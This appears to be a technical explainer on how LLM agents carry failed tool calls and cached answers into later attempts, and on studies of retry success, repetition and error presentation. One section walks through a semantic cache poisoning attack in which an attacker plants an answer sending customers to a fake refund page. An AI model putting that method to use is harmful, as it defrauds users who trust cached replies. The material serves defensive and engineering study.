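# Cache poisoning and persisted error context in the retry and fallback mechanisms of LLM agents

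## How agents store failed attempts and reuse answers

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, calling tools such as a database query or a file editor. Tools fail and models make mistakes, so agents often retry. An *attempt* here means one run at a task or one tool call, ending in success or failure. Each model run also costs money, so many services save some by caching earlier answers and reusing them.

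Storing failed attempts and reusing answers both make the outcome of one attempt available to later ones. *Persisted error context* is material from a failed attempt that stays in stored state and reaches a later attempt. A *poisoned entry* is a cached answer that an attacker chose and that other users' queries can retrieve.

The example throughout is an imaginary online shop. Its customer-support agent has one tool, which looks up orders by number in the shop's database. To save money, the shop has put a cache shared by all customers in front of the agent.

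### The agent loop

A customer asks where order 48213 is. The *harness*, the software around the model, sends the model this question and a description of the lookup tool. The model can't run the lookup itself, so it replies with a tool call containing the tool's name and the order number. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers building on its Claude models, the harness runs the tool and then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. This repeats until the model answers the customer without making another call.

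The model retains no information between requests, so the harness has to send everything again each time. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, each request carries the standing instructions, the project's background material, and every earlier message and tool result. The stored record of messages, tool calls and results is the *transcript*, and it grows with each step.

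A failed call goes into the same record. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out that the model receives a tool failure only as text in the history. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, the harness returns the error text as the tool's result and sets the `is_error` flag to true. One example is a weather lookup that returns a connection error (HTTP 500). In another, the call lacks a required parameter, and Claude will retry such a call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Each retry adds another call to the transcript and, if it fails, another error text. The form of the text depends on the tool and the framework. The standard openings that Woo and colleagues collected include "Error:" and the first line of a Python traceback, which shows where the code failed.

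Some retries never appear in the transcript. LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, can rerun a failed step automatically. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, its retry policy allows three attempts by default, including the first, with a wait of about half a second that doubles after each retry. If a step times out, LangGraph clears what that attempt wrote before starting the next. For the model, this amounts to a *clean restart*, a retry without the failed attempt in its record. The step can also check which attempt it is on and call a different service from the second attempt onwards, which is a *fallback*. Once the retries run out, though, an error handler may copy the error into the agent's state. In LangChain's example, the handler records a payment timeout in a status field that later steps can read.

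### Four kinds of error

Whether to repeat a call depends on why it failed. Woo and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error.

A *transient* error, such as a dropped connection, a rate limit, or an HTTP 503 code from a service that is briefly unavailable, should clear up without any change to the request. The agent should repeat the same call if doing so is safe. Looking up an order twice does no harm. But if the shop added a refund tool and a refund request timed out, the refund may still have gone through, and a second request might pay the customer twice. Woo and colleagues would therefore limit advice to retry to calls that only read data, calls that have the same effect however often they run (idempotent calls), and calls behind a system that filters out duplicates.

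The message for a *fixable* error shows what to change. An editing tool may report that the text to replace must not be empty, or the shop's lookup may report that the order number is missing. The agent should fill in the value and call again. An *unrecoverable* error will persist even if the agent retries with new arguments. For example, if the database refuses access because the agent lacks a permission, the agent should stop and tell the user.

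The rest are *ambiguous*, and the right response depends on the case. Woo and colleagues give the example of a missing file; for the shop, it would be "order not found". The customer may have mistyped the number, may have placed the order a minute ago, or may be asking about a deleted order. They class HTTP 404, the web's code for "not found", as ambiguous because services use it for both temporary and permanent conditions.

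Sorting errors by their wording alone works poorly. Woo and colleagues wrote rules based on the error texts of common languages, libraries and protocols, and applied them to ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures. The rules attached the correct guidance to 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9% and none to the remaining 66.3%. The program that ran the tool usually has better information about a failure than the text it passes on, so they propose that it report the kind of failure as well as that one occurred. They have not tested this, but it seems the sensible default for anyone who writes both the tools and the harness.

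### Where a result can outlive its attempt

An error text or an answer can survive in six places, which differ most in who can read it afterwards.

| Place | What it holds | Who can read it later |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and tool results | Every later step of the same conversation |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the agent's state, usually with the transcript in it | Any run that continues under the same thread ID |
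| Long-term memory | Facts saved for other conversations | Any conversation that searches the same namespace |
| Exact-match response cache | Whole answers | Anyone who sends an identical request |
| Semantic cache | Whole answers | Anyone whose query is close enough in meaning |
| Prefix cache | The model's intermediate calculations, no answers | Requests from the same organisation that begin with identical text |

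A failed call stays in the transcript until something removes it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can do this by compacting the history into a summary or by rewinding the conversation to an earlier turn. A summary can still mention the failed call, but rewinding far enough removes it permanently.

Checkpoints let an agent continue after a crash. LangChain's *Checkpointers* describes how LangGraph saves one at every step and stores it under a thread ID, which typically stands for one conversation. After an error, the harness loads the latest checkpoint and retries the unfinished work. Starting from an empty state requires a new thread ID, because sending a new message does not clear the thread. When several steps run in parallel and one fails, LangGraph keeps the results of those that succeeded and does not run them again. This saves work, but it also means a retry won't correct a wrong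 result that raised no error.

Other frameworks return to a different point. When a turn fails in Genkit, an open-source framework for AI applications, it leaves a snapshot of the last good state, according to the guide *Agent error handling*. In the guide's sample code, which resembles the shop's case, a request to look up order 123 fails, and the program reloads the snapshot and asks the agent to try order 456.

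Long-term memory is more widely accessible than a checkpoint because any thread can read it. LangChain's *Stores* explains that LangGraph files each memory under a *namespace*, a label that divides the store into parts and need not be specific to one user. Searches match by prefix, so a search under "alice" also returns everything filed under "alice, memories" and "alice, preferences". If the shop's agent saved the note "the order system is down" in a namespace common to all customers, any later conversation could retrieve it.

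The caches share a common design, which Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, a paper from the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, write as

k = H(S(d, m), id).

Here d is the input and m is its metadata, such as the dimensions of an image. S turns both into one string of data, and H computes the *cache key* k from that string. The system later uses k to find the stored value. In an exact-match cache, H is a hash function, which reduces any input to a short code, so in practice changing even one letter gives a different key. In a semantic cache, H is an embedding model. The optional last term, id, names the user or group that the entry belongs to. Without it, all users share one pool of entries, as in the shop.

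Unlike the other caches, the prefix cache stores no answers. It stores the intermediate values a model computes while processing its input, which OpenAI calls key-value states, so that a later request starting with the same text can reuse them. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that a hit requires completely identical text and that the response is the same as it would have been without the cache. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shares these caches between organisations. A prefix cache that works as designed therefore cannot give one customer another's answer, although Wu, Ying and colleagues found serving software in which weak hash functions broke this guarantee. The prefix cache affects retries mainly through cost. A change anywhere in the transcript forces the model to process everything after that point again, so deleting an early failed call can cost more than leaving it in.

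### One lookup in a semantic cache

To compare two sentences by meaning, a semantic cache first converts each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows align. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

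Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the shop's cache holds the question "How long do I have to return something?" with the embedding (3, 4), and a new customer asks "Can I send back a coat I bought two weeks ago?", which gets (12, 5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 12 + 4 × 5 = 56. The embeddings, drawn as arrows, have lengths 5 and 13, so the cosine similarity is 56 / (5 × 13), or about 0.86.

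The cache serves a stored answer only if the score reaches the *similarity threshold*. With a threshold of 0.80, the new customer gets the stored answer and the model never runs, which is called a *cache hit*. With a threshold of 0.90, the same score is a miss, so the question goes to the model and the cache stores the new question and its answer as another entry.

*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, presented by Wu, Wang and colleagues at NDSS in 2026, describes how GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, matches a new query to stored ones. GPTCache picks out the few stored queries with the closest embeddings, then scores them again with a second, more accurate model. Its default similarity threshold is 0.80, and a lower threshold produces more hits and more wrong answers. The built-in caches of the cloud providers AWS, Azure and Alibaba use one model for both stages.

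A score of 0.86 measures how similar the embeddings of two questions are, not an 86% chance that the old answer fits. The shop may well have different return rules for coats and for sale items, so the old answer could be wrong.

### A failed lookup and a planted answer

Bad state can return through the agent's own record or through the shared cache. The customer who asked about order 48213 is an example of the first. The database is down that morning and returns HTTP 503. The harness appends the error to the transcript, the agent apologises that it cannot reach the order system, and the checkpointer saves the exchange under her thread ID. By the afternoon the database is working again, and she writes "Any news?" in the same chat. The harness loads the thread, so the model receives her question after the morning's tool call, the error and its own apology. The transcript does not show that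 the database has recovered. The model may call the tool again, or it may repeat the apology without calling it.

So far the damage is limited to one customer's thread. But if the cache also stored the apology as the answer to "Where is my order?", the next customer with a similar question would receive it even if the database were working again.

In the second route, an attacker poisons the cache without any failed call. The attacker opens an ordinary customer account and sends a question whose embedding is close to that of "How do I get a refund?", worded so that the reply directs the reader to a fake refund page. The cache holds nothing similar yet, so the model answers and the cache stores the question and answer. The attacker then asks the plain question to check that the fake answer comes back. After that, the cache returns it to customers who ask about refunds. Each of these is a normal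 cache hit, so the harness has no error to log and no failed call to retry. A customer who doubts the answer and asks again gets the same entry.

Wu, Wang and colleagues carried out attacks of this form against GPTCache and all three cloud services, using only an ordinary user's access. Semantic caches can also store the actions an agent took in response to a query, such as calling an outside service. A planted entry then triggers the wrong action as well as the wrong text. Two older attacks work similarly. DNS cache poisoning plants a false address in the directory that computers use to find websites, and web cache poisoning plants a harmful page in a store that serves many visitors. Wu, Wang and colleagues trace both older attacks to missing access control and verification.

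## Measuring whether a failed attempt harms the next one

In the shop, the model received the morning's database error and its own apology along with "Any news?" Such persisted error context could mislead the model or steer it away from something that doesn't work. A fair comparison to find out which keeps the task the same and changes only what the model sees. Comparing first attempts with retries changes the tasks too, because a harness retries only the ones that failed. Those are harder on average, so retries would succeed less often even if the harness deleted every trace of the failure.

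### Wrong drafts in the context

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose on reasoning problems when the prompt includes wrong solutions. They call this loss contextual drag. They gave 11 models each problem on its own, with one wrong solution, and with two. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025), two question-answering benchmarks (GPQA and MMLU-Redux), a code-reasoning test, and a number puzzle. The wrong solutions, or drafts, were real model outputs, often from a different model than the one being tested. They prompted the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution.

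On the mathematics, most of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) lost about 10 to 20 percentage points. The extremes lie far apart. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of OpenAI's GPT-5 and of its much smaller open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B:

| Competition | GPT-5, no draft | One wrong | Two wrong | GPT-OSS-20B, no draft | One wrong | Two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
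| AIME 2024 (10 problems) | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| AIME 2025 (13 problems) | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| HMMT 2024 (16 problems) | 76.6 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (21 problems) | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

One wrong draft in the prompt lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 27 to 38 points. GPT-5 lost about 6 points in two competitions and next to nothing in the other two, and a 6-point drop on 13 problems amounts to less than one problem. To save money, Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models only on the mathematics problems, so the larger losses they found on GPQA and MMLU-Redux all come from open-weight models. Prompt length can't explain the losses, because correct drafts in the same position generally raised accuracy.

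Cheng and colleagues selected the test problems for difficulty. They first ran the open-weight models without drafts, picked the three best on each task, and kept only the problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 569 of the 2,629 in MMLU-Redux. The loss would probably be smaller over a whole benchmark. The selection matters less for retries, since a harness also retries mostly the problems that a model sometimes gets wrong. I worry more about the drafts themselves, because they are wrong pieces of mathematics without the error messages or test output that a failed agent run usually includes.

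To see whether models reuse a draft's reasoning, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four whole numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches join. *Tree edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one tree into another. For example, given 4, 4, 10 and 10, the wrong draft (10 × 10 + 4) / 4 gives 26 and the correct (10 × 10 − 4) / 4 gives 24. The distance between their trees is 1 because only the plus sign has to change.

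After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it than those they wrote without it. This held even when the researchers deleted the sentence allowing the model to reuse sound ideas. A solution can resemble a wrong draft and still be correct, as the example shows, so the distances are evidence of copying, and the evidence of harm comes from the accuracy scores.

Labelling the draft as incorrect helped some models but not others. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% with or without the label. GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.3% with no draft, 43.8% with an unlabelled draft and 25.0% with a labelled one. The label raised the score of NVIDIA's Nemotron-32B from 67.5% to 76.9%, still below its 83.8% with no draft. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models tested did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. This may be because the label rules out one option in a multiple-choice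 question, although GPQA is also multiple choice and showed no such gain.

Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at the answers in which the model had judged the draft to be wrong. In these answers, both Nemotron models beat their no-draft scores in all four competitions, while GPT-OSS-20B still scored 9 to 24 points below its own. This comparison makes every model look better because it leaves out the runs in which the checking failed. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote over separate answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

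Two remedies recovered part of the loss. The first, *denoising*, has the model clean up the draft before using it. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no draft and 16.9% with a wrong one. Rewriting the wrong draft raised the score to 33.3%, and filtering it against a strategy the model had worked out separately raised the score to 43.7%. Results varied considerably between models and tasks, and a few cleaned-up drafts led to better scores than no draft. The extra passes at least doubled the cost of running the model.

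As a second remedy, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which the model checks a draft, reuses it if it is correct, and otherwise starts afresh. With one wrong draft, its AIME 2024 score rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached without a draft. Its scores on the other three competitions rose by only 2 to 7 points, and it became worse at using correct drafts.

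### A formula for contaminated retries

Contextual drag concerns single answers. For agents that make several tool calls per attempt, Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a formula. An attempt consists of T calls in a row, and all of them have to succeed. In the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε0. In every later attempt the failed one is still in the transcript, and the probability rises to ε1. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p0 = (1 − ε0)^T and each retry with the lower probability p1 = (1 − ε1)^T. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

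P(success within K) = p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)].

Yang applies this to a commercial coding agent. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent resolved 76.1% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With p0 = 0.761, p1 = 0.113 and K = 3, both retries fail with probability 0.887² = 0.787, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.213. Since 23.9% of the tasks need a retry, retries add 0.239 × 0.213 = 0.051, for a total of 0.812, or 81.2%.

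If all three attempts were independent and each had a 76.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Yang attributes the 17.4-point difference to contamination and advises clearing the context before every retry.

### Task difficulty explains the same figures

The agreement with 81.2% is not evidence for the formula, because Yang found p1, the one free parameter, by solving the formula for the value that produces 81.2%.

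Differences in task difficulty can produce the same two figures without any contamination. If 81.2% of the tasks are solvable, each with a 93.7% chance of success per attempt, and the agent never solves the rest, it solves 0.812 × 0.937 = 76.1% of all tasks on the first attempt. Within three attempts, it solves nearly all the solvable tasks, or about 81.2% of the total. The table compares four sets of assumptions by the number of tasks solved out of 1,000.

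| Assumption | After 1 attempt | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, all tasks equally hard | 761 | 943 | 986 |
| Contaminated retries, p1 = 0.113 | 761 | 788 | 812 |
| No contamination; 81.2% of tasks solvable at 93.7% per try, the rest never | 761 | 809 | 812 |
| No contamination; 73.1% of tasks always solved, the rest at 11.3% per try | 761 | 788 | 812 |

Verdent gives no figure for two attempts, which might have distinguished 788 from 809. But the last row would still match the contamination row, because in both the share still unsolved after K attempts is (1 − p0)(1 − p1)^(K−1). A success curve alone therefore cannot show that failed attempts do harm, however many attempts it covers.

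It is also unclear whether these retries were contaminated. Yang assumes they shared one context. Verdent describes them as consecutive attempts on the same issue and likens them to a developer's trials and rollbacks, but does not say whether the agent could see its earlier attempts.

The paper's other data suggest that task difficulty is the better explanation. *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025) compares two coding agents, *USEagent* and *OpenHands*, on a mixed set of programming tasks. USEagent solved about 33% of the tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, whereas five independent attempts would be expected to solve 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, against an expected 79.0%. Yang treats the attempts as fresh restarts and attributes the gaps of 37 and 35 points to task difficulty. These gaps are about twice the one attributed to contamination in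 Verdent's case, though over five attempts instead of three. Solving the restart formula for USEagent anyway gives a p1 of about 7%, compared with 33% on the first attempt. The formula would therefore indicate severe contamination in runs that, according to the paper, had none.

Yang also proves that a clean restart always beats a contaminated one, but the proof assumes p1 < p0, which is the point in doubt.

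One more theorem in the paper concerns the best number of steps per attempt for a fixed budget of B tool calls, with K = B/T. Its proof sets out to minimise

g(T) = (1 − ε0)^T (1 − ε1)^(B/T)

as an approximation to the probability that every attempt fails. Under the restart formula that probability is (1 − p0)(1 − p1)^(K−1), and g is a different quantity, a product of chances that individual calls succeed. There is a sign error too. Writing a for log(1/(1 − ε0)) and b for log(1/(1 − ε1)), the logarithm of g is −aT − bB/T. Its second derivative is −2bB/T³, which the paper prints as positive. The recommended depth, T* = √(Bb/a), therefore makes g as large as possible, when the aim was to make it small.

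For Verdent, Yang assumes eight calls per attempt, which gives ε0 = 0.034 and ε1 = 0.239. With a budget of 24 calls, the theorem recommends about 14 calls per attempt, which leaves fewer than two attempts. The restart formula gives this plan a 37% chance of failure, compared with about 19% for three attempts of eight calls and less than 2% for six attempts of four calls. Under the formula, shorter attempts always do better because each is more likely to succeed and the budget allows more of them. But a task that needs eight calls can't be finished in four, so neither the theorem nor its correction is a basis for setting retry limits.

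### How often agents repeat a call

Repetition is a more direct sign that a failed attempt is influencing the next step. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them, for 1,920 trials in all. Its Loud/Quiet benchmark uses four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, and a wrong value in the right format. The share of trials with at least three consecutive calls to one tool ranged from 12.5% for the missing tool to 22.2% for the wrong value.

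Most of these agents were not stuck in a loop. Only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials had three or more calls in a row to the same tool with the same arguments. In the other cases the agent changed the arguments, and some tasks may require using one tool several times. Kraishan gives no rate for trials without a fault, so we can't tell whether the 22.2% is an increase.

Most of the faults also had little effect on the outcome. Because models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%, but in those runs the agent had lost a capability as well as received an error message.

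*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found identical calls much more often than Loud/Quiet did, partly because it counted any two identical calls in a run rather than three in a row. When Gemini-3-Flash chose its calls one at a time, it repeated a call with the same arguments in 30% to 45% of cases on two question-answering benchmarks. With a search tool that returned only its top result, the share reached 66.9%. When the model planned further ahead, the rates on the two benchmarks were 1.9% and 5.9%.

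Models also repeat themselves when revising text. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised a text to meet set constraints, with exact feedback after each draft. Depending on the task, between 78.7% and 90.2% of the failed runs produced the same complete text more than once. Among runs still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of success in the next four were about 94% lower at the highest level of repetition than at the lowest. Hard cases could cause both the repetition and the failures, so this association doesn't establish that repetition caused the failures.

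Repeating a call is sometimes the right response, for example after a temporary error. Woo and colleagues found that five of six open models retried in at most 37% of such cases. However, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that failed calls in the context make models more likely to repeat them, and the token-level causes of this effect bear on the choice of remedy. Testing whether the effect makes an agent succeed less often requires comparing retries with and without the failed attempt in the context.

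### A randomised retry test

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published the closest comparison in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*. They had gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, try to fix 75 real bugs in Python projects, six times each. Its fixes passed the relevant tests in 268 of 449 first attempts (59.7%). They then restored the original files and retried each of the 181 failures several ways, including once with no record of the failure and once with the failed attempt's transcript.

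Without the transcript of the failed attempt, 29.8% of the retries succeeded. The success rate had halved even with no failed attempt in the context, because the retried tasks had all failed once already. With the transcript, 39.2% succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for this 9.4-point difference runs from −0.5 to +18.9, so the transcript may make no difference. A repeat with the larger gpt-5.4 gave a difference of +10.6 points, with an even wider interval.

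This is some evidence against a large harm, at least for this set-up. The agent received a shortened transcript in a new prompt, with a notice that the attempt had failed, and worked on clean files. An agent that continues in the same conversation, with its half-finished edits still in place, could do worse. When Ye and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites, 11 of the 71 successful retries with the transcript failed other tests that the reference fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 without it. Excluding these retries reduced the transcript's advantage to 5.0 points, with an interval from −4.3 to +14.3.

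The answer can also depend on the model and the number of attempts. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared plain retries with retries that received the model's own written reflections on its failures. On WebShop, a simulated online store, reflections raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate within six attempts from 39% to 55% and lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%. In a separate experiment on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, retries with reflections were 1 or 2 points ahead of plain retries from the second to the fourth attempt and 1 point behind at the fifth.

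A team can run a similar test on its own agent:

1. Choose tasks whose outcome a program can check, for example whether the shop's agent reports the right delivery date. Leave out actions that are unsafe to repeat, such as refunds.
2. Run the first attempt as usual. If it fails, restore files, databases and other outside state to where they started, then assign the task at random to kept or cleared history.
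3. Keep the model, instructions, tools and call limits the same in both groups. Switch off response caches, because a retry with cleared history sends the same request as the first attempt and could get the failed answer back from the cache.
4. Leave each task in its group for all further attempts and stop at the first success. Count a retry that runs out of time or context as a failure.
5. At each attempt number, compare the share of all assigned tasks that each group has solved so far.

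The last step uses all assigned tasks because the groups stop being comparable after the first retry. If keeping the history helps with the easier tasks, the group that keeps it will have harder tasks left for the third attempt, and its success rate on third attempts alone will look worse than it should.

The test needs many tasks because results vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found, across 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. With a simple random split and one retry per task, the test needs about 710 failed tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the retry success rate from 30% to 37% at the usual 5% significance level.

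Retrying each failure both ways, from copies of the same starting state, is more efficient. Ye and colleagues estimate that their version would need 106 to 210 tasks with failures to detect a 7-point difference. Adding tasks helps more than retrying the same failure more times, because retries of the same failure tend to end the same way. Across five kinds of retry, 63 of their 181 failures never succeeded and 17 always did.

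The team should also fix the number of tasks before it starts. Ye and colleagues looked at their results after 46 tasks, when the transcript was ahead by 18.6 points. In the remaining 29 tasks, it was behind by 5.9 points.

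## Choosing what the next attempt should see

Suppose the shop's agent looks up order "#48213", and the tool returns an error stating that an order number may contain only digits. The harness has five main options for what to show the model before it tries again.

| Option | What follows the customer's question in the next request |
|---|---|
| Keep the exchange | The call with "#48213" and the error |
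| Delete it | Nothing, so the request is the same as before the failed call |
| Replace it with a description | One line from the harness, such as "attempt 1 failed: order number badly formatted" |
| Keep it and add a note | The call, the error, and a new message with the cause and the next step |
| Block the call at decoding | The call and the error, but the software that generates the model's text rules out the same call |

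Most harnesses keep the exchange. Whether another option works better depends on the kind of error, the model, and how much its output varies between runs.

### How a failed call makes its own repetition likelier

A harness keeps the error so that the model will avoid the call that caused it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan tests whether this works by comparing how likely a model is to write a failed call before and after the failure enters the transcript. The *corrective gain* is

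G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where C is the transcript before the attempt, a is the failed call, o is the error message, and π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a after C. If G is positive, recording the failure makes the call less likely. If G is negative, recording it makes the call more likely, which Gumaan calls *feedback inversion*. The unit is the nat, and a gain of −1 nat means that the call has become about 2.7 times as likely.

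Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. A program made each failing call by breaking a correct one in a set way, for example by misspelling the tool's name or writing the date in words. The results therefore did not depend on which mistakes each model tends to make.

The gain was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate calls, one correct, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but only by 4.30 nats.

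Under *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token, none of the models would have written the failed calls beforehand, but afterwards they reproduced them exactly in 19% of cases. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated 27% to 43% of the calls. The other three repeated 3% or fewer.

To separate the call's wording from the error's meaning, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, n, that only acknowledges the call:

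copying term = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n)

The terms add up to −G. In the office tests, copying made up 14.50 of the 17.38 nats, or 83%. The meaning term was slightly positive, perhaps because the error message contains the tool name and the argument again. It would have been negative if the models had used the error to avoid the call. In a second set of tests, on repairing short Python programs, the meaning term was slightly negative but far too small to offset the copying.

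Neither a longer error message with a hint nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably lowered the probability of the model repeating the failed call. Replacing the call and its error with a short description from the harness removed 76% of the effect. A bare "attempt 1 failed" did slightly better than a full description on the same models, so the benefit comes from removing the call's wording. The effect grew by 0.71 nats when the error quoted the call, as Python error messages often do, and by 3.33 nats when the same call had failed twice.

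### Less repetition, but no more success

Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. A run counted as a loop if it used all its steps and repeated an action.

| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop | Tokens generated per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
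| Kept the exchange | 10 | 31% | 29% | 67 |
| Kept it and added "do not repeat" | 14 | 24% | 17% | 47 |
| Replaced it with a description | 8 | 16% | 8% | 64 |
| Deleted it | 8 | 80% | 67% | 69 |
| Kept it and blocked the call | 10 | 8% | 12% | 69 |
| Used a description and blocked the call | 8 | 7% | 4% | 66 |

Deletion caused far more repetition than any other option. In the full runs, the failed call was the model's own first choice. Deletion restores the transcript from before the attempt, so under greedy decoding the model makes the same call again. Corrective gain doesn't capture this problem because those tests used wrong calls that the program had built and the models would not have chosen. Deletion would look perfect by that measure alone, since it returns the call's probability to its starting value.

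To block a call, the decoding software keeps a list of failed calls. When the model has written all of a failed call except its last token, the software rules out that token. Ruling out the first token would also exclude the corrected call, which usually starts the same way. The block cut repetition to 8%, but the model solved no extra tasks. In one run, the model kept the same wrong call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

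With the description, the model solved two fewer tasks than with the full exchange, although Gumaan writes in the discussion that success rose. With 24 tasks, a difference of two could be chance. With the instruction not to repeat, the model solved four more tasks (a gain of 17 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 33), but the instruction had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why it helped. Repetition was also not the only problem, since in 18% of its actions the model wrote prose instead of making a call, for example announcing that it had cancelled a meeting.

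The description needs no extra model call and reduced the total input per run from 2,764 to 2,602 tokens. The block adds nothing to the input but requires control over decoding. A harness that calls a hosted model can instead compare each proposed call with the failed ones and refuse to run exact repeats.

That makes sense only when repeating the call can't work, as with Gumaan's errors, none of which were temporary. After a temporary error, such as a 503 from the order database, the agent should repeat the call.

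### Adding a note in a new turn

Woo and colleagues tested whether models take the right next step after temporary, fixable and unrecoverable errors. They compared five ways of presenting the failure:

| Form | Failed call and error | Text added |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance, at the end of the error |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance, at the end of the user's request |
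| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance, in a new user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance, in a new user message |

The note names the failed call, its arguments and the error. The guidance is one sentence that depends on the kind of error: repeat the call, correct the value, or stop and tell the user. Since the guidance states the right action, the tests measure how well models follow it and are weak evidence of how well they diagnose errors.

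The studies tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all under greedy decoding. The same guidance worked better in some positions than in others. After a temporary error, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 0% of cases with form C0, 8% with C1, and 100% with C2. The guidance sentence itself also mattered. When Woo and colleagues moved the error into a note without that sentence, Qwen2.5-7B stopped correctly after 30% of unrecoverable errors, down from 100%.

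In C2, Llama models almost always kept calling the tool after an unrecoverable error, which is a serious flaw. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases in C0, 2% in C2 and 100% in C3. Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in C2, even when the researchers added "Do not call any tool again." It never stopped in C4 either, but it stopped in 98% of cases in C3. A new user message therefore did not make this model stop unless its own failed call was also in the transcript.

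On average, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points among the smaller models and by 5.3 among the larger ones. Without those two Llama models, C3 trailed C2 by 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.8 points lower with C3. C3 is still the safer default because it avoids a severe failure in some models and lowers the others' scores only slightly.

Woo and colleagues also injected errors into six recorded coding sessions. C3 raised the share of correct next steps by 34 points over C0 in both models they tried. It also beat C2, by 12 points with the larger model and 4 with the smaller one, though the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

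### Does the note help finish the task?

A correct next step doesn't guarantee a finished task, so Woo and colleagues built C3 into the software that runs the model and tested it on two benchmarks. This version had to recognise each error from its text.

One benchmark was ToolMaze, from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks use 270 simulated tools. In a faulty task, a tool returns either an error or a plausible but wrong result, and the fault either clears after one call or is permanent. Woo and colleagues used only errors, and only in the simplest tasks, which offer no alternative tool, so when the fault is permanent, an agent passes by stopping.

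| Models | Fault | Passed without the note | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion parameters | Temporary | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| 7–8 billion parameters | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | Temporary | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | Permanent | 51.0% | 62.0% |

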